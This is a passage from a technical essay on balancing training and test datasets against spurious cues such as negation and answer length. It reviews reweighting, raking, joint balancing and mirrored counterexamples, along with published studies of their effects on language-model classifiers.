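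Dropping and reweighting both depend on counterexamples. If negation agreed with the label in 95% of the 200 answers, dropping would leave only 20 answers. Reweighting would give each of the ten counterexamples a weight of 10, for an effective sample size of 38. With no counterexamples, dropping would leave nothing, and reweighting would have no answers to weight in the missing combinations.

The third method, adding examples, does not have this problem. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images, pairs each question and image with a second image for which the same question has a different answer. A model can no longer do well by reading only the question. For the 200 answers, the researcher would need to add at least 30 negated incorrect answers and 30 plain correct ones, bringing the total to at least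 260.

She could also pair every answer with a new one that has the same form but the opposite label. "No, bats are not blind" is correct, and "No, bats are not mammals" is incorrect. Both have the same length, opening and number of negations, so the pair balances all of these cues at once, along with any other shared cues she forgot to list. But adding examples can introduce new cues. If she wrote only the incorrect answer in each pair, or had a language model write it, the label would again depend on who wrote the answer, as it does in HaluEval QA.

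The last method is to vary the cues independently of the label when writing the data. For 200 answers and two cues, the researcher would ask for 25 answers in each of eight categories, from "correct, negated and long" to "incorrect, plain and short". No answers are wasted, and the cues and label are jointly balanced. With ten cues, she could choose each cue's value at random for every answer, regardless of the label, which balances all combinations on average.

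Snoek and colleagues also think it is best to prevent the problem before collecting data, but point out that this isn't always possible. For example, a person's brain size is unknown until after the scan. A researcher building a fine-tuning dataset can easily plan the length of answers and their use of negation, but often notices other cues only once the answers exist.

### Raking for several cues

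Weights that balance one cue usually leave the others slightly unbalanced. After the researcher weights the 200 answers to balance negation, correct answers make up 50.7% of the total weight of the long answers. Multiplying these weights by a second set that balances length would unbalance negation again.

Raking, or iterative proportional fitting, solves this by repeating the adjustments. Survey statisticians use it to make a sample match the known shares of, say, each age group and each region. Here the targets are equal weighted totals for the two labels at each cue value:

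1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Rescale the weights so that correct and incorrect answers each total 45 among the negated answers and 55 among the plain ones.
3. Rescale the new weights so that the totals are 47.5 each among the long answers and 52.5 each among the short ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the totals are close enough to their targets.

After the first round, length is exactly balanced, but correct answers still hold 51.3% of the weight among negated answers. The second round reduces this to 50.2%, and further rounds bring it as close to 50% as needed. The final weights range from 0.66 to 1.71 and give an effective sample size of 180, so balancing the second cue barely reduces the effective sample size.

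Each additional two-valued cue adds one more condition, so a few hundred examples can support marginal balancing on ten cues but not balancing on all 1,024 combinations. Raking can still fail if every hedged answer in the data is incorrect, because no set of weights can then balance hedging. If only two hedged answers are correct, their weights may become so large that the model's behaviour depends on those two, so the researcher should check the largest weights and the effective sample size before training.

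### What balancing guarantees

Suppose a rule looks only at one cue and assigns the label g(c) to every example with the value c. Its accuracy on the training data is

Σ P(c) · P(y = g(c) | c)

where the sum runs over the cue's values. If the cue is balanced, P(y | c) is equal to P(y) at every value, so the accuracy is an average of the shares of the labels that the rule assigns. It can't exceed the share of the commoner label. No rule that uses one balanced cue alone can therefore do better on the training data than always guessing the commoner label. On the 140 answers, every rule based on negation scores exactly 50%.

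A somewhat stronger result holds for logistic regression. If the classifier receives only a separate flag for each balanced cue, the training loss is lowest when every flag has a weight of zero. With these weights, the predicted number of correct answers among the answers with each flag equals the actual number, so no small change in a weight lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex, no larger change lowers it either.

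But these results cover only what a model can gain from the cues alone, and a real model also sees the rest of the text. The symmetry argument for zero cue weight extends the guarantee to a model that also has the intended feature, but only in the simple setting of the worked maximum-margin example.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, prove a more general result for weights of the form P(y)P(c)/P(y, c). On the reweighted distribution, the best possible predictor depends only on the part of the input the label influences, and its expected loss stays the same when the association between cue and label changes. Their proof assumes that the label and the cue are correlated without either causing the other, that a model can recover the relevant part of the input, and that every combination of label and cue value occurs.

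A model also does not learn the best possible predictor from 200 examples. Makar and colleagues say that reweighting alone removes the dependence on the shortcut with unlimited data but produces noisy estimates when data is limited. They therefore add a training penalty that makes the model's internal representations similar for the two cue values.

### Combinations that survive

When the researcher drops answers at random, the numbers of long and short answers fall roughly in proportion. Of the 60 negated correct answers, 40 were long and 20 short, so an exactly proportional selection of 30 has 20 long and 10 short. The table shows this subset next to the original data and a jointly balanced subset. Each entry gives correct answers first, then incorrect ones.

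| Group | Original 200 | Proportional subset | Jointly balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated and long | 40 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Negated and short | 20 / 20 | 10 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Plain and long | 10 / 35 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| Plain and short | 30 / 35 | 30 / 20 | 30 / 30 |
| Total | 100 / 100 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 70 |

In the proportional subset, both negation and length are balanced, with 30 long answers and 40 short ones in each class. But a rule that labels an answer correct if it is negated and long, or plain and short, still classifies 20 + 30 correct answers and 20 + 20 incorrect ones accurately. That is 90 out of 140, or 64.3%, almost as good as the 65% that negation alone achieved on the original data. Raking has the same weakness, since the rule scores 64.6% with the raked weights.

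Joint balancing removes this rule. Applied to the 140 answers in the proportional subset, it leaves only 100, because it has to drop ten answers from each of the four groups. Applied to the original 200, however, it leaves 140, as many as marginal balancing did. The researcher still drops 30 negated correct answers, but chooses only long ones. Joint balancing on the full dataset is therefore worth trying first when there are two or three cues.

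Joint balancing can require removing more examples than marginal balancing. It doesn't here, because no two groups with the same negation value have opposing surpluses. In the proportional subset, however, the negated long answers have ten more correct than incorrect examples, and the negated short answers have ten more incorrect than correct. These surpluses cancel under marginal balancing but not under joint balancing. Joint balancing also lowers the effective sample size under reweighting, from 182 when the weights balance negation alone to 161 when they balance all four groups of the original 200 examples.

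As a compromise between the two conditions, the researcher can balance selected pairs of cues. For example, she can combine negation and length into a single cue with four values before raking, and leave the other cues as they are. Ten cues form 45 pairs, which is too many to balance comfortably with 200 examples, so she has to choose pairs whose cues a model could plausibly combine.

A logistic regression on separate flags cannot use a combination of flags that still predicts the label after balancing, but that offers little protection in practice. A language model's activations may already represent a combination such as "a long denial", and a linear probe could then read it directly.

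### Can balancing go too far?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words or short combinations always leaves longer combinations that a model can exploit. Their example has four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the words are balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing pairs would leave the same problem with triples, and so on.

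At the other extreme, balancing can remove everything worth learning. In Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example, the input is two binary digits and the label says whether they differ. Each digit is balanced, and only the pair determines the label. Adding examples until the pairs are balanced too leaves a model nothing to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove all spurious correlations and still preserve enough signal.

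This is a good argument against the ideal of balancing all features, which was its target, but it is less of a problem for a researcher who balances a short list of surface cues. In the digit example, the pair is the intended feature, so balancing it is a mistake. In the jointly balanced answers, every group still contains correct and incorrect answers, which differ in whether their claims are true. Balancing negation and length together does not remove that difference. The drawback is that the researcher has to decide which features are surface cues, and any cues not on her list remain.

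Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe how people built harder datasets that models soon solved. Several were made by adversarial filtering, which removes examples that are easy for an existing model. Models essentially solved these within a year or two, and scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%. They see this as an arms race in which larger models exploit ever subtler correlations. The scores alone don't establish this, because they would also rise if models had become better at the task. Filtering by difficulty also differs from balancing a named cue, because it can remove examples that are easy for a legitimate reason.

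Finally, they argue that balancing is undesirable even when it works. People rely on default assumptions when context is missing, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. A dataset balanced to remove them would teach the model that receiving a gift is no evidence of happiness.

As with the negation cue in TruthfulQA, whether this matters depends on where the model will be used. Removing a default that still holds there lowers accuracy, as it did for Matton and colleagues' balanced models. But a researcher testing whether a probe detects truth needs to exclude defaults such as "denials are usually true". Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing methods are still useful, because they reduce some spurious correlations and so improve generalisation.

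### Cues that change the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a cue can be uninformative about the label even though changing the cue changes the label. His hypothetical example uses sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", each made of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and labeled by sentiment.

If reviewers in the dataset happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts positive sentiment, even though replacing it with "sushi" does not change the sentiment of the sentence. Balancing should remove this kind of association. Negation, however, affects sentiment even when it is balanced. If 10% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones are negated, changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the sentiment of a sentence.

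In the same dataset, "delicious" and similar words strongly predict the label, as they should. Negating 10% of the positive sentences and 90% of the negative ones would make these adjectives uninformative, but negation would then predict the label. Balancing both the adjectives and negation requires negating half of the sentences of each kind, and no natural text looks like that. Eisenstein concludes that full balance is extremely rare in realistic language and that identifying which associations are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

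*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further and argues that features the label really depends on are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza". A model should neither ignore the features the label depends on nor treat them as decisive.

This distinction affects how the researcher tests the model trained on the 200 answers. Padding an answer with a few empty words does not change whether it is true, so the model's prediction should stay the same. Inserting "not" usually does change whether the answer is true, so the prediction should usually change too. A model that ignored negation would pass a test for reliance on the cue but fail at judging truth. Balancing negation removes the reward for the rule "negated means correct", but the model still needs to read the word "not".

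### Why the association exists

The third objection is that marginal balancing can succeed or fail depending on the process that made the cue and the label go together in the data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show this in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They call the operation joint balancing because it changes the joint distribution of the label and the cue, but with a single cue it is the same as marginal balancing.

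They tested it in four situations. In three, a model classifies images of handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5, and the cue is coloured noise at the top of the image. The fourth uses Amazon reviews labelled as helpful or not, and the cue is a change to common words, for example "the" to "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". The worst group in the table is the combination of label and cue value with the lowest accuracy.

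| Task | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the association | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Unbalanced | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits | Balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Reviews | Class balance only | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews | Balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Digits with a second cue | First cue balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits, colour also depends on the label | Balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

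Balancing worked well for the plain digits. It failed, as expected, with the second cue, a green cross at the top left or right of the image, because that cue was missing from the list. In the last row, one colour appeared only when the label and the balanced factor were both 0, and the other colour appeared in all other cases. The factor no longer predicted the label, but the colour in the image still did. If all four combinations of label and factor are equally common, predicting the label from colour alone gives 75% accuracy.

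Text datasets could have the same fault. Suppose two people each write 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, so the dataset is balanced by writer. If one of them hedges only in incorrect answers, hedging still predicts the label. Balancing features in the text, such as hedging, is therefore safer than balancing metadata, such as who wrote each answer.

In the digits, the label comes first and determines the image, whereas people label the reviews after reading them. When the label depends on the text in this way, balancing can create an association that did not exist before.

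Suppose two markers judge 400 answers, 100 for each combination of good or poor and long or short, so quality and length are unrelated. The long answers happen to go to a lenient marker, who approves all the good ones and half of the poor ones. The short answers go to a strict marker, who approves half of the good ones and none of the poor ones. The markers therefore approve 150 of the 200 long answers and 50 of the 200 short ones, which makes approval associated with length.

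To balance length, the researcher keeps 50 approved and 50 rejected answers of each length. On average, 33 of the 100 remaining long answers are good, compared with 67 of the 100 short ones. Length no longer predicts approval, but it now predicts quality in the opposite direction. The problem comes from the labels, and having both markers judge answers of both lengths would have prevented it.

This effect can also interfere with other remedies. Some training penalties force a model's predictions to be unrelated to the cue, which makes sense only if the intended feature is also unrelated to the cue. Schrouff and colleagues found that such a penalty worked better on the original reviews than on the balanced ones. A similar penalty considerably improved the balanced model on the digits whose colour depended on the label, but made it worse on the digits with a second cue. The researchers conclude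 that balancing should not be a default and that the remedy should depend on what causes the association.

Accuracy on the reviews fell from 0.658 to 0.574, which they describe as a large sacrifice, but the first figure comes from data where the cue still helps. When the association was absent, the balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 0.583 compared with 0.558. There is better evidence that balancing reduces accuracy in the models trained with the penalty, which were more accurate across test sets when trained on unbalanced data than on balanced data.

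Schrouff and colleagues prove that two strict conditions are sufficient for balancing to succeed. Among examples with the same label, the intended feature must be unrelated to the cue, and among examples with the same cue value, the remaining surface features must be unrelated to both the label and the intended feature. These conditions are more plausible when writers produce answers to order than when markers judge existing ones, as with the 200 answers. A researcher rarely knows enough about the data to confirm the conditions, but she can often find out who wrote and labelled what, and she can use a reversed test set to check whether the model still follows the cue.

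### Below-chance scores on balanced data

Balancing also affects how a researcher should measure the result. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging in which careful balancing leads to an accuracy of 0%.

Suppose an experiment has four runs, each with one measurement under condition A and one under condition B. Because the order might matter, A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. If the condition has no effect, and the first measurement in each run is always 10 and the second always 20, then A has the values 10, 10, 20 and 20, and B has 20, 20, 10 and 10. Both average 15, so comparing the averages correctly shows no difference between the conditions.

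Cross-validation accuracy can fall below chance even when a variable is balanced across classes. Suppose the variable is 10 for A and 20 for B in two runs, and the reverse in two others. If the first run is held out, the remaining values are 10, 20 and 20 for A, and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so a classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong, and the same happens with every other run.

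The balanced set of 140 answers has the same problem. Leave-one-out testing trains on 139 answers and tests on the remaining one. If that answer is negated and correct, the training data contain 29 negated correct answers and 30 negated incorrect ones, so a classifier that uses only negation predicts "incorrect". The same error occurs for every answer, so accuracy and AUC are both 0. Class balance alone is enough to cause this error. Kohavi noted in 1995 that a classifier that always predicts the more common training label scores 0% in leave-one-out testing on a dataset with equal classes.

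Random five-fold splits cause a milder version of this error, which can hide a real leak or make a useful probe look worthless. Görgen and colleagues' better remedy is to balance each fold. The 140 answers divide evenly into five folds of 28, each with six negated and eight plain answers per class, so a classifier that uses only negation performs at chance. Randomizing the order in the brain-imaging experiment would also bring average accuracy to 50% across repeated experiments, but any single experiment would score 0%, 75% or 100%.

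They recommend running the complete analysis on inputs whose correct result is known. The researcher would replace each answer's text with its negation flag, which should give 50% accuracy, then with the label itself, which should give 100%, and finally with random numbers, which should average 50%. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* uses this approach for two cues, sex and recruitment site, and also tests whether the brain scans predict each cue. After balancing, a model can usually still predict negation from the text, because the word "not" is still there, but it should no longer be able to predict the label from negation.

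### Scores that rise when examples are dropped

Dropping examples can also make a classifier look better than it is. Snoek and colleagues had scans of 217 people and kept 117 or 131 of them, depending on the type of scan, to balance brain size between genders. In many of their analyses, gender then became easier to predict, although they had expected it to become harder because they had removed a strong cue and up to 46% of the data.

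Balancing raised accuracy because it mainly removed people whom the classifier got wrong. To show how this works, Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one in which balancing raised accuracy the most, from 58.9% to 80.1%. The classifier misclassified 75% of the dropped cases but only 20% of the others. They chose this extreme case for clarity, but the real scans showed a difference in the same direction.

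This can happen with the 200 answers, even if the researcher drops answers at random within each group. Suppose a classifier tends to label negated answers as incorrect and plain ones as correct. It labels only half of the negated correct and plain incorrect answers correctly, but 80% of the other two kinds. It gets 121 of the 200 answers right, or 60.5%. Balancing removes 60 answers, all from the two kinds it labels less accurately, and the same classifier gets 91 of the remaining 140 right, or 65%. A classifier with the opposite tendency would score lower after balancing.

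Both scores are correct in this case, but the difference between them doesn't show whether balancing improved the classifier. The researcher should compare models on the same test set and report accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue value. If she drops answers from the training data, she can also score the model on them. The model should do at least as well on these as on test answers of the same kind. If it does worse, the selection was not random.

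Snoek and colleagues consider dropping examples an inappropriate way to control for a cue. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, they instead recommend cross-validated confound regression, which predicts each measurement from the cue and subtracts the prediction. For a probe and a two-valued cue, this means subtracting the average activation of negated answers from the activation of each negated answer, and doing the same for plain answers. The averages must come only from the training folds. When Snoek and colleagues computed the correction on the whole dataset, accuracy fell below chance in some analyses.

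The correction can also remove part of the intended feature. Two thirds of the negated answers are correct, so their average activation includes part of any representation of truth the model has. The correction does not help when fine-tuning on text, because it changes only the activations, not the words.

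## Rebalanced datasets and retrained models

Researchers have balanced real test sets to expose models that rely on a cue, and real training sets to try to keep models from learning the cue at all. Many studies balance only one of the two, and a poor score on a balanced test set doesn't show whether balanced training would have raised it.

### Balanced test sets

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has only 1,210 training examples. Each gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions. One warrant links the reason to the claim, and the other links it to the opposite claim. BERT Large, with 340 million parameters, chose the correct warrant 77% of the time in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for untrained people.

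Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced this score to cues in the warrants. In 64% of examples, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. "Not" was only one of many such cues, and on the test set it was right only 52% of the time. BERT still reached 71% in its best run when given the warrants without the claim or the reason. The median runs are a safer comparison and give a similar result, with 67.5% from the warrants alone and 71.2% from the whole argument.

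Niven and Kao canceled the cues by adding a mirrored copy of every validation and test example. In one original example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, so the correct warrant becomes the other one, that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct once and incorrect once, so a model that uses only the warrants makes the same choice both times and scores exactly 50%.

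BERT's best score on the mirrored test set was 53%, and its median was 50.5%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which is slightly broader than the result supports. The two copies differ only in whether the claim is negated, so a model can beat 50% only if it changes its choice when the claim is reversed. BERT could have failed to do this because it handled negation badly, even if it understood parts of the argument.

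The paper is inconsistent about the training data. Its text describes training on the original examples, but a table caption describes training on mirrored ones. The text is more likely to be right because, according to a footnote, training on mirrored data gave scores above chance, through cues that combined the claim with the warrant. The task's creators had earlier trained simpler models on a mirrored set, and those models scored at chance on the original test set, apparently because they could not learn the task without the cue.

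The Story Cloze Test went through a similar revision. In this test, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the right ending from two. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, built a classifier that used only the endings and reached 71.5% accuracy on the original test set of 1,871 stories. They then collected new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings that matched the right ones in style.

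In one version, a worker wrote both endings and had to keep them similar in length and tone. In the other, a worker edited the real last sentence until the story no longer made sense. The edit could not change the sentence's length by more than three words or just insert "not". The ending-only classifier scored 70.9% on the newly written endings and 69.5% on the edited ones, so neither set of instructions removed much of the leak.

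This is probably because the instructions about length and tone mostly constrained features that were not leaking the label. In the original data, length, sentiment and sentence complexity together predicted the right ending only 50.3% of the time, while short sequences of words predicted it 69.7% of the time. Researchers who ask for matched answers should first find out which features predict the right one.

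Sharma and colleagues then discarded every story on which three checkers did not all agree, which left 1,571 for the new test set.

| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Ending-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Word-vector baseline | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The best model lost 17 points and scored below a classifier that is not given the story. The model was meant to use the sequence of events, which included the events in the endings. The revised test is still not balanced, since that classifier's 64.4% is well above chance. Sharma and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the models on the new endings, so some of the drop may come from cues that changed rather than disappeared.

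These models are all obsolete now, so their scores are only of historical interest, but mirroring is still useful because it also cancels cues that nobody has identified.

### A balanced training set of 500 questions

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) has 500 training questions and 500 test questions about causes and effects. One question gives the premise that a woman hummed to herself and asks whether the cause was that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) reports that RoBERTa, trained on the two options without the premise, chose correctly 59.6% of the time. Some of the leakage came from ordinary words such as "the". In 17% of the training questions, only one option contained "the", and that option was wrong 61% of the time.

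Balanced COPA doubles the COPA training set to 1,000 questions by repeating each question with a new premise that makes the wrong option right. In one example, the new premise is that the woman trembled, so the correct cause becomes that she was nervous. Five fluent English speakers wrote the 500 new premises, with instructions to match the original premises in length and style and to avoid sharing words with the options. On samples of 100 questions from each set, crowdworkers got 97% of the balanced questions and 100% of the originals right.

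The test set stayed the same, with its cues intact. Kavumba and colleagues divided it into 190 easy questions, which the model without premises had answered correctly in all three runs, and 310 hard ones. The frozen model in the last three rows of the table is a linear probe on RoBERTa's activations.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
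| | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa, frozen | 500 original | 76.4% | 79.6% | 74.4% |
| | 500 balanced | 72.4% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| | 1,000 balanced | 76.7% | 73.3% | 78.8% |

Balanced training nearly closed the gap between easy and hard questions for both fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that they relied less on the cues. This applies to RoBERTa too, although the paper's abstract describes that model as apparently not using the cues.

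It is less clear whether balancing made the models better at the task. With 500 balanced questions, accuracy on the hard questions rose by 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, and fell by 1.8 for the RoBERTa probe. Differences between training runs had a standard deviation of two or three points, so these changes are weak evidence either way. Larger gains, of 2.5 to 4.4 points, appeared only with 1,000 balanced questions. No model was trained on 1,000 unbalanced questions, so those gains could come from the additional data. The 500 balanced questions were also less varied, because every pair of options occurred twice.

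The results were still much better than in the argument task. Kavumba and colleagues think this is probably because COPA is easier, since a model can answer many of its questions by association. They also mention that BERT is insensitive to negation, which the mirrored arguments depend on.

### Balancing answer positions

A multiple-choice dataset can also leak the answer through the order of its options, for instance if the correct answer is usually B. Order is the easiest cue to balance because a researcher can move the correct option without rewriting anything. If she includes each four-option question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, position no longer predicts the answer, and she doesn't have to discard any examples.

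In the master's thesis *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, Wang (2024) found that balancing a fine-tuning set and enlarging it both raised test accuracy. The models did best when the training data had the same distribution as the test data. Balancing the positions of correct answers should therefore help most on a test that is also balanced, and could lower the score on a test where B is most often correct.

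A model may keep a preference even after the incentive for it is removed. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that selection bias, where the way options are presented affects which one a model picks, persists through supervised fine-tuning.

Balancing positions also has no effect on cues in the wording. Niven and Kao added a copy of each training example with the two warrants swapped, which balanced their order exactly. BERT's results were comparable with and without the copies, because the word "not" moves with its warrant.

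### Dropping, repeating or weighting examples

Mirroring requires someone to write new text. Dropping, repeating or weighting existing examples takes less effort. Studies of image and text classifiers have compared these options, usually by worst-group accuracy.

*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis that combines two earlier papers, covers four standard datasets, two of images (Waterbirds and CelebA) and two of text (CivilComments and MultiNLI). On CelebA and CivilComments, repeating or upweighting the rare combinations until all had equal influence made worst-group accuracy fall sharply as training went on. Upweighting had a similar effect on MultiNLI.

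The same thing happened when the aim was only class balance. On CelebA and CivilComments, repeating and upweighting examples collapsed, while dropping examples was more stable. Zhang attributes the collapse to overfitting, in which the model sees the few examples of the rare combination within the rarer class so often that it memorises them. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding about weights in large models.

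On Waterbirds, balancing the classes by dropping examples from the larger class slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, because it removed examples from a small group inside that class. A mixed method drops only some of the larger class, then samples from the remaining examples so that each training batch is balanced on average. It beat all three simple methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it did not beat dropping on CelebA.

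A more elaborate method, last-layer retraining, freezes a fine-tuned model and retrains only its final linear layer on held-out data. Ordinary fine-tuning performed as well when it used the best form of class balancing for the dataset. Zhang concludes that last-layer retraining works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced.

That conclusion followed a test of whether margins could explain the benefit of last-layer retraining. Retraining approached the maximum-margin solution far too slowly to explain it, and group accuracy tracked the average margin more closely than the smallest margin. The slow convergence that limits the maximum-margin argument for fine-tuning therefore also matters when only a linear layer is trained.

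Class balancing also changed the effect of model size. On Waterbirds, with the mixture method, replacing a pretrained image model of 3.4 million parameters with one of 88 million raised worst-group accuracy from 69.2% to 81.1%. Without class balancing, a larger model could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. Sagawa and colleagues' warning about large models may therefore apply mostly to unbalanced training.

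### Counterexamples written by a language model

Dropping examples wastes data, and writing new ones by hand is slow. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the missing examples. The cues they studied were concepts rather than words. For example, film reviews that discuss the music are mostly positive, whichever words they use for it.

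In restaurant and business reviews, most reviews that mention food are positive. To balance this, they took negative reviews that didn't mention food and asked ChatGPT to add a mention of it without changing the sentiment. For example, a complaint about a zoo's unclear signs gained a sentence about a small café with limited choices. They added the edited reviews until reviews mentioning food were evenly split between the labels.

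They measured reliance on a concept by comparing a model's accuracy on texts with and without it. Suppose a model correctly classifies 97% of positive reviews that mention food and 94% of those that don't, a difference of +3 points. For negative reviews, the figures are 90% and 94%, a difference of −4. The bias is 3 − (−4) = 7 points, and a model that ignored the concept should have a bias of about zero.

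The table shows DistilBERT's bias on the two concepts where it is strongest and on average over eight concepts. The averages are calculated from the published scores, ignoring sign.

| Training data | Music in film reviews | Style in shoe reviews | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Concept words masked | 8.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Examples dropped | 7.7 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
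| Counterexamples added | 4.1 | 9.2 | 2.7 |

Adding counterexamples reduced the average bias the most. It also raised accuracy on reviews that mention the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%, while dropping examples left it almost unchanged, at 79.4%. Masking the ten words most associated with each concept did the least, presumably because reviewers have many other ways to mention music or style.

These averages probably overstate the improvement somewhat. Zhou and colleagues applied the methods only to concepts whose bias had exceeded 1 point in the first round of training. Some of those values would have been high by chance and would have fallen in a second round even without balancing. But chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 12.1 to 4.1 for music.

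The bias for style hardly changed, even though its labels were balanced. This may be partly due to the measure, which, like Shinoda and colleagues' tests, compares different texts rather than edited versions of the same one. The measured bias will therefore stay above zero if positive reviews that discuss style are simply easier to classify.

Adding generated text can also make authorship a cue for the label, as it is in HaluEval QA. Among reviews that mention food, most of the generated ones are negative, so traces of ChatGPT's style would now predict the negative label. A researcher can reduce this risk by having the language model also rewrite some examples with the common label, so that generated text appears under both labels.

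### Balancing thousands of words at once

*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* is the most discouraging study of balanced training data. Serrano, Dodge and Smith reweighted four datasets of 100,000 to 550,000 examples each, aiming to make thousands of words equally common with every label. They included every word that occurred at least 100 times and searched for the weights that came closest to balancing them all.

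Some words were extremely unbalanced across labels. In SNLI, "nobody" appeared in 2,368 training examples labelled as contradictions and in only 13 with another label. With three labels, balance requires those 13 examples to carry two thirds of the weight, so each has to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. A model trained with such large weights on 13 examples can memorise them.

The next table shows how much a label's share among examples containing a given word or phrase differs, on average, from its share overall. The phrases are 200 randomly chosen two-word sequences. The table has no phrase figures for MultiNLI because the reweighting failed there.

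| Dataset | Words before | Words after | Phrases before | Phrases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

On three datasets, reweighting brought single words closer to balance but moved two-word phrases further from it. On SNLI, the gap for phrases doubled. Among the 200 answers, for example, half of the 40 short negated ones were correct at first. After proportional dropping had balanced negation and length separately, 30 of those 40 remained, and only 10 were correct.

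Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data. For about 50 words per label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples containing the word, with its usual label and with other labels. A model that had not learned the associations should do equally well on both. On SNLI and QQP, the difference remained significant in all three runs, with p-values no higher than 0.000012. On QNLI, where the evidence had been weak from the start, it was no longer significant.

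Smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed the difference on all three datasets, so pretraining was not the only cause. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the model may learn single-word associations through the phrases that contain them. They also note that the unusual examples remain less varied however much weight they get, and that some may be of poor quality.

They conclude that altering the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. P-values do not measure the size of a difference, and with large test sets a small gap can produce a tiny p-value. On SNLI, the p-values rose from between 10⁻³⁵ and 10⁻²³ to around 10⁻¹⁴, so the bias may have shrunk considerably. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue.

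Above all, they tested only reweighting, the method least effective on large models, and applied it to thousands of words at once. The study does not show what would happen if a researcher dropped examples to balance five suspected cues. It does give her a good reason to check combinations of cues after balancing, because balancing cues one at a time can make their combinations less balanced.

### Audit-Prune

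In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues published Audit-Prune, a cleaning procedure guided by their six-feature check on TruthfulQA. It deletes question pairs until the check barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Deleting whole pairs keeps the classes balanced.

1. Fit the logistic regression on the six features and measure its cross-validated AUC.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it supports the cues that the classifier uses.
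3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is 0.53 or lower.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep the AUC at or below 0.53. Repeat until no more can return.

The score for a pair is

b = Σ |β| · |Δz|

where the sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Here β is the classifier's weight for a feature and Δz is the value for the correct answer minus the value for the incorrect one, in standard deviations.

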